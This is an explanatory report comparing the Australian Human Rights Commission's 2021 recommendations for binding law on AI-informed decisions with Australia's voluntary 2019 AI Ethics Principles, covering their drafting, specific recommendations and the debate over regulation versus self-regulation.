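# The Australian Human Rights Commission's case for binding AI law and Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles

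## What are the AI Ethics Principles, and what is the Commission's human rights approach?

Australia's AI Ethics Principles are eight voluntary principles for businesses and government agencies that design, develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). The federal Department of Industry, Innovation and Science published them on 7 November 2019, after public consultation on a draft by Data61, the data arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. In the same years, the Australian Human Rights Commission ran its own inquiry into new technology. It argued instead that law should be the main control on AI that companies and agencies use to make decisions about people, with ethical principles in support.

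Neither body makes law. A department carries out government policy. It can publish guidance on its own authority, but to bind companies its minister has to take a bill through Parliament or make rules under an existing Act. The Commission has less power. Parliament set it up under the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986 as an independent body to promote and protect human rights, and on a subject like AI it can inquire, consult and recommend. The Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018) lists four major partners that contributed expertise and some resources to the inquiry: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney. The Commission kept sole responsibility for the content.

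### Self-regulation, co-regulation and law

Much of the disagreement is about how much legal force rules should have. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), which concluded the Commission's inquiry, takes its definitions from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecommunications and broadcasting regulator. Under self-regulation, an organisation or a group of similar organisations writes and enforces its own rules, without the backing of legislation. Microsoft's AI Principles are an example, because Microsoft both wrote them and judges whether it has followed them.

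Under co-regulation, an industry develops rules together with government, and legislation makes them enforceable. Australia's telecommunications consumer code works this way. If a company restricts a customer's access to a service when they apply, the code requires it to explain the general nature of its reasons, and the regulator, ACMA, can direct it to comply. Government can also make binding law without the industry's cooperation. For example, section 21P of the Privacy Act 1988 requires a lender that refuses consumer credit because of "credit eligibility information" (broadly, what credit-reporting bodies hold on the applicant) to give the applicant specific information about the refusal in writing.

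The AI Ethics Principles don't fit neatly into this scheme, because a government department wrote them. In practice they work as self-regulation, the category in which Farthing and colleagues place most AI ethical frameworks (the Commission's term for sets of principles meant to guide AI development and use). A bank or an agency decides whether to adopt the Principles, interprets them and checks its own performance. No regulator can penalise it for ignoring them.

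### Data61's draft

The May 2018 federal budget funded an ethics framework as part of a $29.9 million package that also covered a technology roadmap and a standards framework. The department funded Data61 to write a discussion paper, which the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, Karen Andrews, released on 5 April 2019. Her *Seeking feedback on ethics of artificial intelligence* said the government wanted principles and practical measures that organisations could use "as a guide".

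Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) wrote *Artificial Intelligence* under a steering committee from industry, government and community organisations, and held workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) points out that Data61 is itself a Commonwealth body that develops AI for the government, so the drafters were writing partly for people like themselves.

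Dawson and colleagues reasoned from case studies. In one, the Houston school district in Texas used an automated system to assess teachers and in some cases to fire them. The software was proprietary, so teachers could not see how it reached its results. Their union sued, and the district settled and stopped using the system. Dawson and colleagues tied the case to fairness, transparency, contestability (a person's ability to challenge a result) and accountability, which became four of their eight draft principles.

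A fifth, "generates net-benefits", required an AI system to bring people benefits greater than its costs. "Do no harm" barred developers from designing civilian systems to harm or deceive people, and required organisations to minimise any bad outcomes when deploying a system. "Regulatory and legal compliance" required a system to comply with all relevant international, federal, state and local law. The last principle was privacy protection. The principles came with a toolkit of measures for putting them into practice, including impact assessments, outside review and recourse for people harmed by a system.

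The drafters described human rights law as the product of centuries of ethical thought, and said their task was to make existing laws and principles workable for new technology. The Commission had started from much the same premise a year earlier, when it called in its Issues Paper for existing human rights standards to be applied and saw no need for new ones. According to Conventus Law (2019), the department said the draft framework was neither legal guidance nor a substitute for law.

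### The consultation and the final text

The public consultation ran until 31 May 2019 and received about 130 submissions. Its seven questions all started from a set of principles. Respondents could say whether anything was missing or which tools they needed, but they were not asked whether some of the content belonged in legislation.

Several submitters asked for changes that resembled those the department later made. Access Now (2019), a digital rights organisation, wanted a framework founded on human rights. It objected to the net-benefits test, under which a system could do more good than harm overall and still badly wrong a small group. It also criticised the treatment of harm, under the heading "Unintended harm is still harm". NSW Young Lawyers' *Submission on the Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asked for a separate principle on information security and a better description of the legal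 compliance principle, but did not ask the department to drop the latter. The federal privacy regulator, the OAIC, drew attention to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Australia had signed up to those principles on 22 May, nine days before the consultation closed.

It is unclear whether the Commission lodged its own submission. It had said in 2018 that it would contribute to related government processes, and it had ties to the drafters. Data61 was one of the Commission's supporting partners, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh both sat on the Commission's expert group and reviewed Data61's paper. iTnews' *Federal govt to create AI ethics guidelines* noted that the paper acknowledged the Commission's work.

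The Australian Government's final list, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), has eight headings, as the draft did. The table shows each one next to its closest match in the draft.

| Final principle | In one line | Closest draft heading |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment | Generates net-benefits |
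| Human-centred values | AI systems should respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy | None; takes over part of "do no harm" |
| Fairness | AI systems should be inclusive and accessible, and free of unfair discrimination | Fairness |
| Privacy protection and security | AI systems should respect privacy rights and keep data secure | Privacy protection |
| Reliability and safety | AI systems should reliably do what they are for | None; takes over part of "do no harm" |
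| Transparency and explainability | People should know when AI significantly affects them, and be able to find out when they are dealing with it | Transparency and explainability |
| Contestability | People should have a timely way to challenge AI that significantly affects them | Contestability |
| Accountability | Those responsible for each stage of a system should be identifiable and answerable, with human oversight possible | Accountability |

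No principle in the right-hand column replaces "Regulatory and legal compliance". Law is mentioned only in the explanatory text, for instance in a sentence under fairness about complying with anti-discrimination law. "Do no harm" is no longer a heading, but parts of it remain under other principles. The objection to deception is now under human-centred values, alongside unfair manipulation and unjustified surveillance, and the concern with bad outcomes is under reliability and safety.

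The addition of human rights to the list is the most important change for a comparison with the Commission. The explanatory text under human-centred values allows interference with certain rights where it is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate", which is close to the test human rights lawyers use. The OECD is a likely source for both new headings, since its list includes "human-centred values and fairness" and "robustness, security and safety". *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (2026) traces the Australian framework to a different document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE, but the framework could have drawn on both.

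Some of the smaller edits softened the text. Seven of the eight draft principles contained the word "must", while every final principle uses "should". The draft gave people a way to challenge any algorithm that "impacts" them. The final version requires the impact to be significant, but it covers impacts on communities and the environment as well as individuals. The draft also held people accountable for an algorithm's effects "even if the impacts are unintended", a phrase the final version omits. Neither version had legal force, so the edits removed no enforceable rights, but they reduced what an organisation would be promising if it signed up.

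The department said it had made these changes after analysing the submissions with the help of experts from business, academia and community groups (quoted in Salinger Privacy, 2019). This explanation gives no reason for dropping any particular heading. One plausible reason is that companies have to obey the law anyway, and a voluntary principle of legal compliance could make obedience look optional. Anna Johnston of Salinger Privacy and several colleagues had told the department that the draft misdescribed privacy law, above all by treating a person's consent as the normal basis for using their data when it is one exception among several. Johnston thought the department had responded to such criticism by backing away from the law altogether. She added that nobody had contacted her or her colleagues about their submission.

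The department was more explicit about new legislation. A November 2019 blog post, *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies*, quotes it as saying that the framework might need supplementary regulations, but that government should make new ones only where the law had clear gaps that the market had failed to fill.

Five companies agreed to test the Principles: the banks NAB and Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft, and Flamingo AI, a small AI firm. *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, a release from the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, said the aim was to make sure that the Principles brought practical benefits. It called them voluntary and said that they "complement existing AI obligations and regulations".

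### The Commission's project

The Commission launched its Human Rights and Technology project at a conference in Sydney on 24 July 2018, nine months before Data61's draft came out. Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner, led the project. An Issues Paper published that month opened a first round of consultation. In January 2019, the Commission and the World Economic Forum published *Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper on governance and leadership.

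The discussion paper was planned for early 2019 and the final report by early 2020, but both ran about a year late. The discussion paper appeared on 16 December 2019, less than six weeks after the AI Ethics Principles, and made 29 proposals in 232 pages, as the Global Government Forum's *Australia sets out proposals to protect public from dangers of emerging tech* (2019) reported. The month before, the federal government had conceded in court that its "robodebt" scheme was unlawful. The scheme calculated debts by assuming that welfare recipients earned a steady income all year, and left people to prove that they owed nothing. Santow said that new technology was too often being "beta-tested" on vulnerable people. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission calls for ethical AI* (2019), he said that people needed to better uphold accountability and the rule of law when developing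 and using AI.

The Commission called the discussion paper "written in pencil rather than ink" and invited comment. It finished its work during the COVID-19 pandemic and released the Final Report, dated March 2021, in May of that year. The report makes 38 recommendations. Its chapters on AI deal mainly with "AI-informed decision making", the Commission's term for decisions in which AI is a material factor and which have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as refusing a loan or cancelling a welfare payment.

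### The five elements

The Commission sums up its human rights approach in five elements, whose initials spell PANEL. Participation means that the people a technology affects have a say in decisions about it, along with experts and civil society. Accountability means that someone monitors whether governments and companies comply with human rights standards, and that mechanisms exist to enforce those rights. Non-discrimination and equality means that the principles of anti-discrimination law apply to new technology, with particular attention to vulnerable people. Empowerment means that people understand how a technology affects their lives and can get a review or a remedy. Legality means that the law should recognise human rights as enforceable, including in the use of new technology.

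The AI Ethics Principles contain much of this too. Their fairness principle covers discrimination and, in its explanatory text, consultation with the people a system may affect. The transparency and contestability principles cover much of empowerment, and accountability is a separate principle. Farthing and colleagues listed the Australian Government among the supporters of a human rights approach and cited the Principles as evidence. The Commission did not think law alone was enough. It also wanted developers to consider human rights while designing a product, a practice it calls "human rights by design".

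Legality is the element with no counterpart in the Principles, and it matters more in Australia than it might elsewhere. Australia has signed seven core human rights treaties, but a person cannot rely on a treaty in an Australian court until Parliament has written it into domestic law, and in 2021 the country had no national bill of rights. An organisation that promises to respect human rights, in line with the second principle, may therefore be promising to respect rights that no court would enforce against it.

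If an employer uses AI to rank job applicants and the system marks people down for a disability, the Disability Discrimination Act 1992 already gives them grounds for a complaint, whether or not the employer knows about the fairness principle. But if an applicant only wants to know why the system ranked her low, she relies on the Principles, under which the employer should disclose the key factors and offer her a timely way to object. If it does neither, she will usually have no legal claim to an explanation because, as Farthing and colleagues noted, Australian law entitles people to reasons from a private body only in limited circumstances.

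## What would the Commission have made law that the Principles left voluntary?

The Commission wanted Parliament to enact much of what the AI Ethics Principles set out on transparency, contestability, accountability and privacy, and to bind government agencies more tightly than companies. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) lists all 38 recommendations, of which twenty (numbers 2 to 21) concern AI in decision making. In nine of these twenty, the Commission recommends a new statute or an amendment to an existing one, and in another it recommends changes to the law, policy and guidance on government purchasing. Most of the others are for guidance, research or voluntary schemes.

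The table sets the recommendations, by number, beside the principles they come closest to.

| Principle | What the Commission wanted to make binding | What it left to guidance or encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | No direct counterpart | No direct counterpart |
| Human-centred values | Human rights impact assessments by agencies (2) | Human rights impact assessments by companies (9, 15) |
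| Fairness | No new duty, since discrimination law already applies | Guidelines on applying that law to AI (18) |
| Privacy protection and security | A right to sue for serious invasions of privacy (21); a facial recognition law (19) and a moratorium until it takes effect (20) | None |
| Reliability and safety | Human rights requirements for AI tools that the government buys (16) | Voluntary standards, certification and supervised trials (14) |
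| Transparency and explainability | Notice of AI use by agencies (3) and companies (10); explanations of agencies' decisions (5, 6) | Guidance on giving reasons (7); research on explainable AI (12) |
| Contestability | Merits review of agencies' decisions (8) | None |
| Accountability | A presumption that companies are liable for their decisions (11); adverse inferences against companies that cannot produce evidence (13) | Guidance on human review and oversight (17) |

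### Notice and reasons

Recommendations 3 and 10 would have legally required agencies to tell people when AI was a material factor in an administrative decision, and companies to do so when it was a material factor in a decision affecting someone's legal or similarly significant rights. Agencies would also have had to explain how to challenge the decision. Farthing and colleagues presented the duty on companies as a way of applying the transparency principle, so here the Commission was proposing to give legal force to what the department had already written.

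In a 2020 poll for the Commission, 85 per cent of respondents thought it important to know when a computer program had made an automated decision about them. The Digital Industry Group, which represents technology companies including Google and Facebook, warned that uninformative default notices might only cause "notice fatigue". The Commission replied to concerns about breadth that the duty covered only material uses of AI in significant decisions. That would limit the number of notices, but it would do less for a loan applicant who is told only that AI was involved. Neither recommendation specifies a penalty for organisations that fail to give notice.

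Australian courts do not recognise a general duty on officials to give reasons, but federal statutes give people a right to them for many government decisions. Section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires written reasons to include at least the findings on important facts and the evidence behind them. Recommendation 6 would have amended that section so that "decision" expressly included one made with automation or other AI. Anyone with a right to reasons could also have asked for a technical explanation in a form that an expert could check, because an official's account might be plausible but misdescribe what the software did.

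This amendment would not have created any new right to reasons. Recommendation 5 was stricter and would have barred an agency from making any decision for which it could give neither reasons nor a technical explanation. This would have ruled out some forms of machine learning for administrative decisions, however accurate they were. Farthing and colleagues accepted that such systems may be impossible to explain, but they did not think this excused a government from basic accountability.

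In a 2018 tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an official had used a computer program to generate a letter about a taxpayer's debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision the court could review, because a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with the way agencies now make them. Recommendation 6 would have dealt with this problem only for the giving of reasons. The Commission said only that reform might become necessary for review by the courts.

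### Review and liability

The contestability principle leaves each organisation to design its own way for people to challenge AI, which at some agencies might be just a complaints desk. Recommendation 8 would have guaranteed merits review, in which an independent tribunal considers the case afresh and can replace the original decision with a better one. Judicial review, which the Constitution guarantees against Commonwealth officers, is narrower because a court examines whether the process was lawful. If it was not, the court usually sends the matter back to the original decision maker.

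Many government decisions already carried a right to merits review, so Recommendation 8 would have changed the law only for AI-informed decisions that lacked one. The Commission allowed for rare exceptions, such as on national security grounds. In the consultation, Commonwealth Bank and the Actuaries Institute were among those who warned that human intervention can increase the risk of error. This is a stronger argument against having staff reconsider every output than against letting people appeal particular decisions they believe are wrong.

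The Commission proposed two measures for companies that would matter mainly once a dispute had reached a court or regulator. One of them, Recommendation 11, is a rebuttable presumption. Unless someone showed good reason to conclude otherwise, a court would presume that a company responsible for making a decision is legally liable for it, even if AI made it. A claimant would still have to show that the decision was wrongful. A lender could not escape a claim simply by blaming the firm that sold it the software, though it could try to recover its losses from that firm. Microsoft and others thought existing law was sufficient. Farthing and colleagues agreed that existing law would resolve most cases, but wanted the presumption for the ambiguous ones.

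Courts and many regulators can order a company to produce information. Under Recommendation 13, the company would have to comply even if its technology made that difficult. If it failed to comply for that reason, the court or regulator could draw an adverse inference, which means treating the missing information as a sign that something was wrong with the decision. This would make a finding against the company more likely.

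### The missing ban on "black box" decisions

Nobody can work out why a "black box" system produced a particular result. In the executive summary of the Final Report, the Commission says it recommends legislation to prohibit companies from using such AI in decision making, but no numbered recommendation does this. In chapter 6, on the private sector, Farthing and colleagues call opaque AI "unacceptable" in decisions that affect people's significant rights, but the legislation they then propose, Recommendation 13, does not prohibit it. The shorter summary has the same mismatch, because a diagram of private-sector measures includes "No 'black box' AI" but the list contains no such rule.

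The Commission's 2019 discussion paper went further, proposing to prohibit AI-informed decision making that could not produce reasonable explanations and raising the possibility of a right to reasons from companies. Telstra and Amazon Web Services objected that such rules could inhibit innovation. Other submitters worried about cost and commercial secrets, and Commonwealth Bank thought restrictions on opaque decisions would breach the convention that law should not favour one technology over another. The Commission came to accept that companies faced "genuine commercial and technical obstacles" to explaining their decisions. The line in the executive summary may be left over from the earlier position, or may loosely describe Recommendation 13. Under the numbered recommendations, a company could keep using an opaque system until a court or regulator demanded evidence from it.

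The executive summary also recommends a practical way to appeal to a body that can review companies' AI-informed decisions, but no numbered recommendation covers this either.

### Privacy, facial recognition and discrimination

In 2021 individuals could enforce few privacy rights themselves. The Privacy Act regulated how agencies and some companies handled personal information, but a person could not sue directly for a breach. Recommendation 21 would have created a statutory cause of action for serious invasions of privacy, meaning a right under an Act of Parliament to sue over them. The Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended one in 2014. Farthing and colleagues wanted a broad version covering intentional, reckless and negligent invasions by public and private bodies. Opponents feared more litigation and a threat to press freedom.

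In Recommendation 19, the Commission asked the federal, state and territory governments to regulate facial recognition and other biometric technology, which identifies people by physical features. In Recommendation 20, it asked for a moratorium until the new laws took effect. Both recommendations covered only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and other high-risk uses, such as policing, so people could still unlock their phones with their faces. The Commission was most worried about "one-to-many" systems, which search for a face among many stored ones. Their error rates differ by skin colour, gender and disability, and when police use them, an error can lead to a false accusation.

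Farthing and colleagues cited a 2020 ruling against South Wales Police, who had used facial recognition on crowds in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that individual officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It also found that the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court could act because rights to privacy and equality were already enforceable.

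The Commission asked for much less on fairness. Because discrimination law already covers decisions made with AI, it sought only the resources to write guidelines (Recommendation 18). It thought more targeted reform might be needed, for example where a system relies on a proxy, such as a postcode that can stand in for race. It had already examined the problem with Data61 and three other organisations in a November 2020 technical paper. The paper simulated an electricity retailer using AI to decide which customers to offer its products to and on what terms, and identified five forms of bias that could result.

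### Two constructed cases

The two people below are invented. "Existing law" means the law as Farthing and colleagues described it in March 2021.

Mara applies for a home loan. The bank's AI system has learned from years of past lending decisions, many made by staff who were prejudiced against women. It gives her a low score, and the bank turns her down.

If the bank has adopted the Principles, it should tell Mara that AI significantly affected the outcome, disclose the key factors and give her a timely way to object. It can ignore this without penalty. The Privacy Act's existing rule on credit refusals helps her only if the bank relied, even partly, on credit eligibility information. She can also complain of sex discrimination, but she may never suspect that it happened.

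Under the Commission's recommendations, the bank would have to tell Mara that it used AI, both before and after the decision if practical. If she sued for discrimination, the bank would probably be held responsible for the system, whoever built it, and the court could draw an adverse inference if the bank could not show how it had scored her. She would still have no general right to reasons, and no tribunal could reconsider the loan. The Principles offer her more on paper, because they include the key factors in the decision and a way to object, but she could enforce only what the recommendations would make law.

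Suppose Tom applies for a government disability payment. The department's AI system rates his medical evidence as weak, and an official refuses the claim because of that rating. The Act governing the payment allows merits review, as many Acts do.

The Principles offer Tom what they offer Mara, but he needs them less because existing law lets him obtain written reasons, seek a new decision from a tribunal and ask a court whether the refusal was lawful. However, the department has no general duty to tell him that it used AI, and its reasons may not show how the system treated his evidence. If the software had refused the claim without an official's involvement, he might also have to argue, because of *Pintarich*, that the refusal was legally a decision.

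The recommendations would have helped Tom at several points. Before using the system, the department would have had to assess its effect on human rights and consult the people most likely to be affected. It would have had to tell him about the AI and how he could challenge the refusal. He could then have taken a technical explanation to an expert and used the expert's findings at the tribunal. If the Act had not allowed merits review, Recommendation 8 would generally have made it available.

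Tom ends up far better protected than Mara, as he would have been if people had made both decisions without AI. The Commission left most of that difference in place because it thought a company's use of AI did not by itself justify a new duty to give reasons.

### Where the Commission relied on encouragement

The Commission's proposals on human rights impact assessments also treated government and business differently. Recommendation 2 would have made an assessment compulsory before any federal agency used AI to make administrative decisions, and the Commission wanted the rule to cover contractors deciding on the government's behalf. The agency would have had to consult the public, identify any official discretion the system would automate, and check that the system complied with Australia's treaty obligations, had a basis in legislation and allowed for human review. It should go ahead only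 if it was sufficiently confident that the system would not breach human rights. Farthing and colleagues pointed to a 2020 Dutch court ruling that an automated tool for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to private life.

Companies would face no such requirement. The Commission asked the government to use the AI Ethics Principles to encourage them to carry out assessments (Recommendation 9), and it also recommended a tool to help them and a public register of the results (Recommendation 15). It said it had "not identified a compelling case" for making assessments compulsory for companies, though it left the question open. It gave little argument for treating a bank's system so differently from a government department's, though it considered both capable of significant harm. Its most effective way to influence companies was probably through government purchasing. A firm that wanted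 to sell decision-making tools to the government would have to protect human rights in their design, and a completed assessment could help it show that it had.

Recommendations 22 and 23 proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office funded wholly or mainly by the government. The office would train regulators, monitor how organisations used AI, advise policymakers and issue guidance. Other recommendations suggested further jobs for it, including an audit of the government's own AI systems (4). It would not become a general AI regulator, so the body that supervised lending, for example, would continue to do so and could ask the new office for technical help. Some submitters wanted the office to promote innovation too. The Commission disagreed, reasoning that many companies already had a commercial interest in innovation, while far fewer bodies concentrated on safety and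 human rights.

### From technology-neutral reform to an AI Act

In 2021, the Commission did not ask for a general AI statute. Farthing and colleagues preferred laws about outcomes, such as a requirement that a certain type of decision be procedurally fair, whatever technology the decision maker used. They generally opposed regulating AI as a technology because its uses were so varied that few legal principles would suit them all, the term "AI" was too imprecise for clear legislation, and dictating how people carried out an activity could stifle innovation unnecessarily. They made an exception for uses as risky as facial recognition in policing.

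The recommendations did not strictly follow this approach. The duty to notify people of AI use would apply only where AI was used, so Parliament would have had to define "AI", a term the Commission considered too vague for legislation.

Two years later, chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use and the industry department was consulting on "responsible AI". In its submission, *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Australian Human Rights Commission again discussed the AI Safety Commissioner, reasons for decisions, facial recognition and impact assessments. It also took a harder line on privacy. It argued that people keep using services they know are bad for their privacy, partly because they lack good alternatives and partly because companies set the terms. Its first recommendation was that the government consider data protection models that do not place the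 main burden on individuals, such as a duty on businesses to act in their customers' best interests when handling their data, or a power for regulators to stop or limit obviously harmful uses.

That argument exposes a weakness in the 2021 package. Notice and a right to sue don't help people who can't act on the notice or afford to go to court. A regulator that can stop a harmful practice can protect people who never learn that it affected them.

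In 2024 the Commission made a further submission on the government's proposed mandatory guardrails, which would have required specific safety and accountability practices from organisations using AI. In 2025 it called for an AI Act. An Act covering AI in general would be open to the objections the Commission had raised in 2021. An Act confined to high-risk uses would be easier to reconcile with its earlier position, which had always allowed direct regulation where the danger to human rights was serious enough.

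## What are the arguments for binding law and for voluntary principles?

The Commission accepted that an AI ethical framework could help people who build or use AI to notice and deal with risks. In section 7.3 of the Final Report, Farthing and colleagues say that any such framework should not be a substitute for law, should be consistent with international human rights law, and should give developers practical guidance.

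### The Commission's three tests

The test about law comes from concern for the person harmed, who usually has no remedy when a company ignores its own principles, unless the company misled customers badly enough to breach consumer law. Farthing and colleagues wrote that no framework could justify leaving people unable to challenge a decision or enforce their rights. They wanted law to govern AI-informed decisions, as it governs other activities, and ethics to guide people where the law should not set a clear rule. For example, no law may settle whether a charity should let a chatbot answer calls from bereaved people.

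The human rights test is based on the claim that ethical frameworks have no agreed foundation. Some draw on law, some on a philosophical theory, and some mainly on the views of whoever wrote them. By contrast, governments have agreed to the human rights treaties, and courts have applied the rights in them to disputes for decades. Farthing and colleagues thought a shared starting point was especially important because many large technology companies operate in several countries.

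People ask for practical guidance because engineers can't build systems from vague principles. Farthing and colleagues gave the example of "do no harm", a heading in Data61's draft. Hardly anyone would disagree with it, but a data scientist can't tell from it what to measure or change. The final AI Ethics Principles have the same weakness. A team that wants its system to be "inclusive and accessible" still has to decide which groups' error rates to compare and how large a difference to accept.

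The Principles do better on the other two tests. They refer to human rights, and the minister presented them as a complement to existing obligations, though they could not serve that purpose where no law covered a subject.

### Do codes of ethics change decisions?

Farthing and colleagues argued that many frameworks had done little to protect people in practice. Their evidence included an experiment reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is an international society for computing professionals that has had a code of ethics since 1972.

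The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

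Everyone then considered the same 11 cases and, for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less during official tests. Others dealt with user data, intellectual property and honesty to customers. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 cases, among either students or professionals.

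The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears in the Final Report. The control group had also been told that the company valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. It was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably. In a case about the responsibility to report a problem, 18 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the second answer, compared with 34 per cent of those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants were also only predicting what they would do, and they may act differently at work.

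Earlier research was mixed. McNamara and colleagues listed six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. The Final Report mentions none of these studies. Some later authors have sided with the Commission. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for example, cites four other works for the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions.

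A result from the Volkswagen case supports the Commission's call for concrete guidance. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had said they would write the cheating software, and the other students were significantly more willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggested that developers might learn more from notorious cases than from a code, though students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. In a release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill called maintaining a robust code "admirable" and asked what else the profession could do.

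Better wording may not help much if employers reward something else. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 respondents who gave release deadlines top priority said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who gave investors' expectations top priority. These groups are small, but their answers point to a reason to prefer law, since a penalty gives employers a reason to slow down. Neither the survey nor the ACM experiment tested whether a legal duty would work better than a code.

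The Commission also relied on *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. The Final Report twice gives the number of frameworks reviewed as 47, but the review compared 36 documents. Forty-seven is the number of separate principles it found in them, which it grouped under eight themes.

The miscount does little damage to the Commission's argument. A more serious limitation is that the review compared texts and did not observe organisations at work. Fjeld and colleagues warned of a "wide and thorny gap" between principles and practice, but they did not measure it. They also found that more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes, which they took as a sign of convergence. This counts against the claim that ethical frameworks have no agreed content, although people can agree that AI should be fair and still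 disagree about what fairness requires.

### Ethics washing

Some critics suspected that the principles were weak on purpose. "Ethics washing" means publishing ethical commitments to look responsible and keep regulation away. Amnesty International complained in *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) that ethics washing had swept through Silicon Valley and that companies were intent on writing the rules themselves. Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, whose work the Commission cited, observed in *AI Governance by Human Rights Centered Design* that ethics initiatives rarely discussed enforcement.

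The charge is about motives, which are hard to prove, and it doesn't fit Australia's Principles well because a government department wrote them. *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?*, published by OpenGlobalRights, suggests a less sinister explanation. Europe, the United States and China were competing over AI, and policymakers may have preferred general ethical guidance because they feared holding back innovation. Whatever the motive, a government that has published principles may feel less pressure to legislate.

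### The case for voluntary principles

Few supporters of voluntary principles wanted AI to be free of law. Dawson and colleagues, who drafted Data61's version of the principles, warned that an ethical framework "on its own will not ensure" safe and ethical AI. They thought driverless cars needed regulation and left room for bans on particularly harmful technologies. They wanted to avoid both over-regulation and a laissez-faire approach. The argument was therefore mostly about how much new law AI needed and how soon.

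One argument against legislating quickly was that Parliament takes time to pass an Act and more time to amend it, while an organisation can rewrite its principles whenever it likes. Dawson and colleagues reported that slow regulatory change had already held up AI systems that might have saved lives. Microsoft, Telstra, the consulting firm KPMG and the Digital Industry Group were among those who told the Commission that self-regulation and co-regulation could adapt more easily than legislation.

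Farthing and colleagues conceded most of this, agreeing that industry rules were quicker to write and revise, could draw on specialist knowledge, and helped businesses to understand and accept regulation. They also acknowledged that some large technology companies had limited the use of facial recognition without waiting for a law. But they wanted industry rules to operate alongside legislation. They reported that most submitters did not want self-regulation to be the only protection for human rights, though people who write to a human rights inquiry are unlikely to be a representative sample. The need for speed is an equally good argument for co-regulation, in which an industry can update its code without a change to the Act behind it.

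Supporters of voluntary principles also wanted room to experiment. Many of the people Data61 consulted feared that over-regulation would drive innovation offshore, hurting small Australian companies and helping multinationals that could afford to comply. Telstra wanted any Australian approach to broadly match those of other developed countries, so that customers would not have to pay to adapt global products to local rules. The Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, asked the government to compare any new regulation with best practice overseas.

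The Commission replied that innovation can flourish when businesses know the limits they must work within, and it proposed supervised trials of new systems. It also presented human rights as a ready-made basis for international cooperation. This argument only partly answers Telstra's concern, because countries that accept the same treaty can still require different paperwork.

The fear of losing business offshore is easier to answer for the decisions that most concerned the Commission. A bank that lends to Australians must follow Australian law in dealing with them wherever its software comes from, so a notice requirement would apply equally to local and imported systems. The fear is more reasonable for a start-up that could develop its product anywhere. Dawson and colleagues reported hearing this worry in consultation but did not estimate how much investment was at risk.

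Both sides argued that their approach would build public trust in AI. Karen Andrews, the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, said the Principles would encourage companies to "practice the highest standards of ethical business" and help to build Australians' trust in AI. The Commission agreed that trust was essential and cited a 2020 survey of 2,575 adults by the University of Queensland and KPMG, in which only 31 per cent were willing to rely on information from an AI system or share information with one. It argued that clear, enforceable rules would do more to earn trust, and quoted the Australian Academy of Science's view that the task was "building trustworthy systems".

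The survey took place about eight months after the government published the Principles, but it can't show that they had failed. Many respondents had probably never heard of them, and the survey did not compare people's trust under voluntary and binding rules.

Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, suggested a compromise he called the "Turing Stamp". Companies could volunteer to have their AI certified as ethical, and independent auditors would check it. This would give customers more evidence than a company's own assurance. The Digital Industry Group advised against any certification scheme because it doubted that there would be enough experts or that certification would help the public make better decisions. The Commission supported the idea of voluntary certification and wanted a taskforce to work out the details.

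The remaining argument was that existing law continues to apply. Microsoft recommended combining it with international standards, industry guidelines and other "soft law". Farthing and colleagues also started with existing law, and wanted regulators to apply it more effectively before Parliament added to it. The two sides differed over gaps in that law, such as the lack of any general duty on lenders to tell applicants that they used AI.

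Some submitters, including the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, wanted to go further than the Commission, which kept a place for self-regulation. The Centre's submission, *Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (2020), focused on people with disability and people experiencing homelessness. The Centre asked for a well-funded independent body to replace industry self-regulation with enforceable rules.

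### Is human rights law a better foundation?

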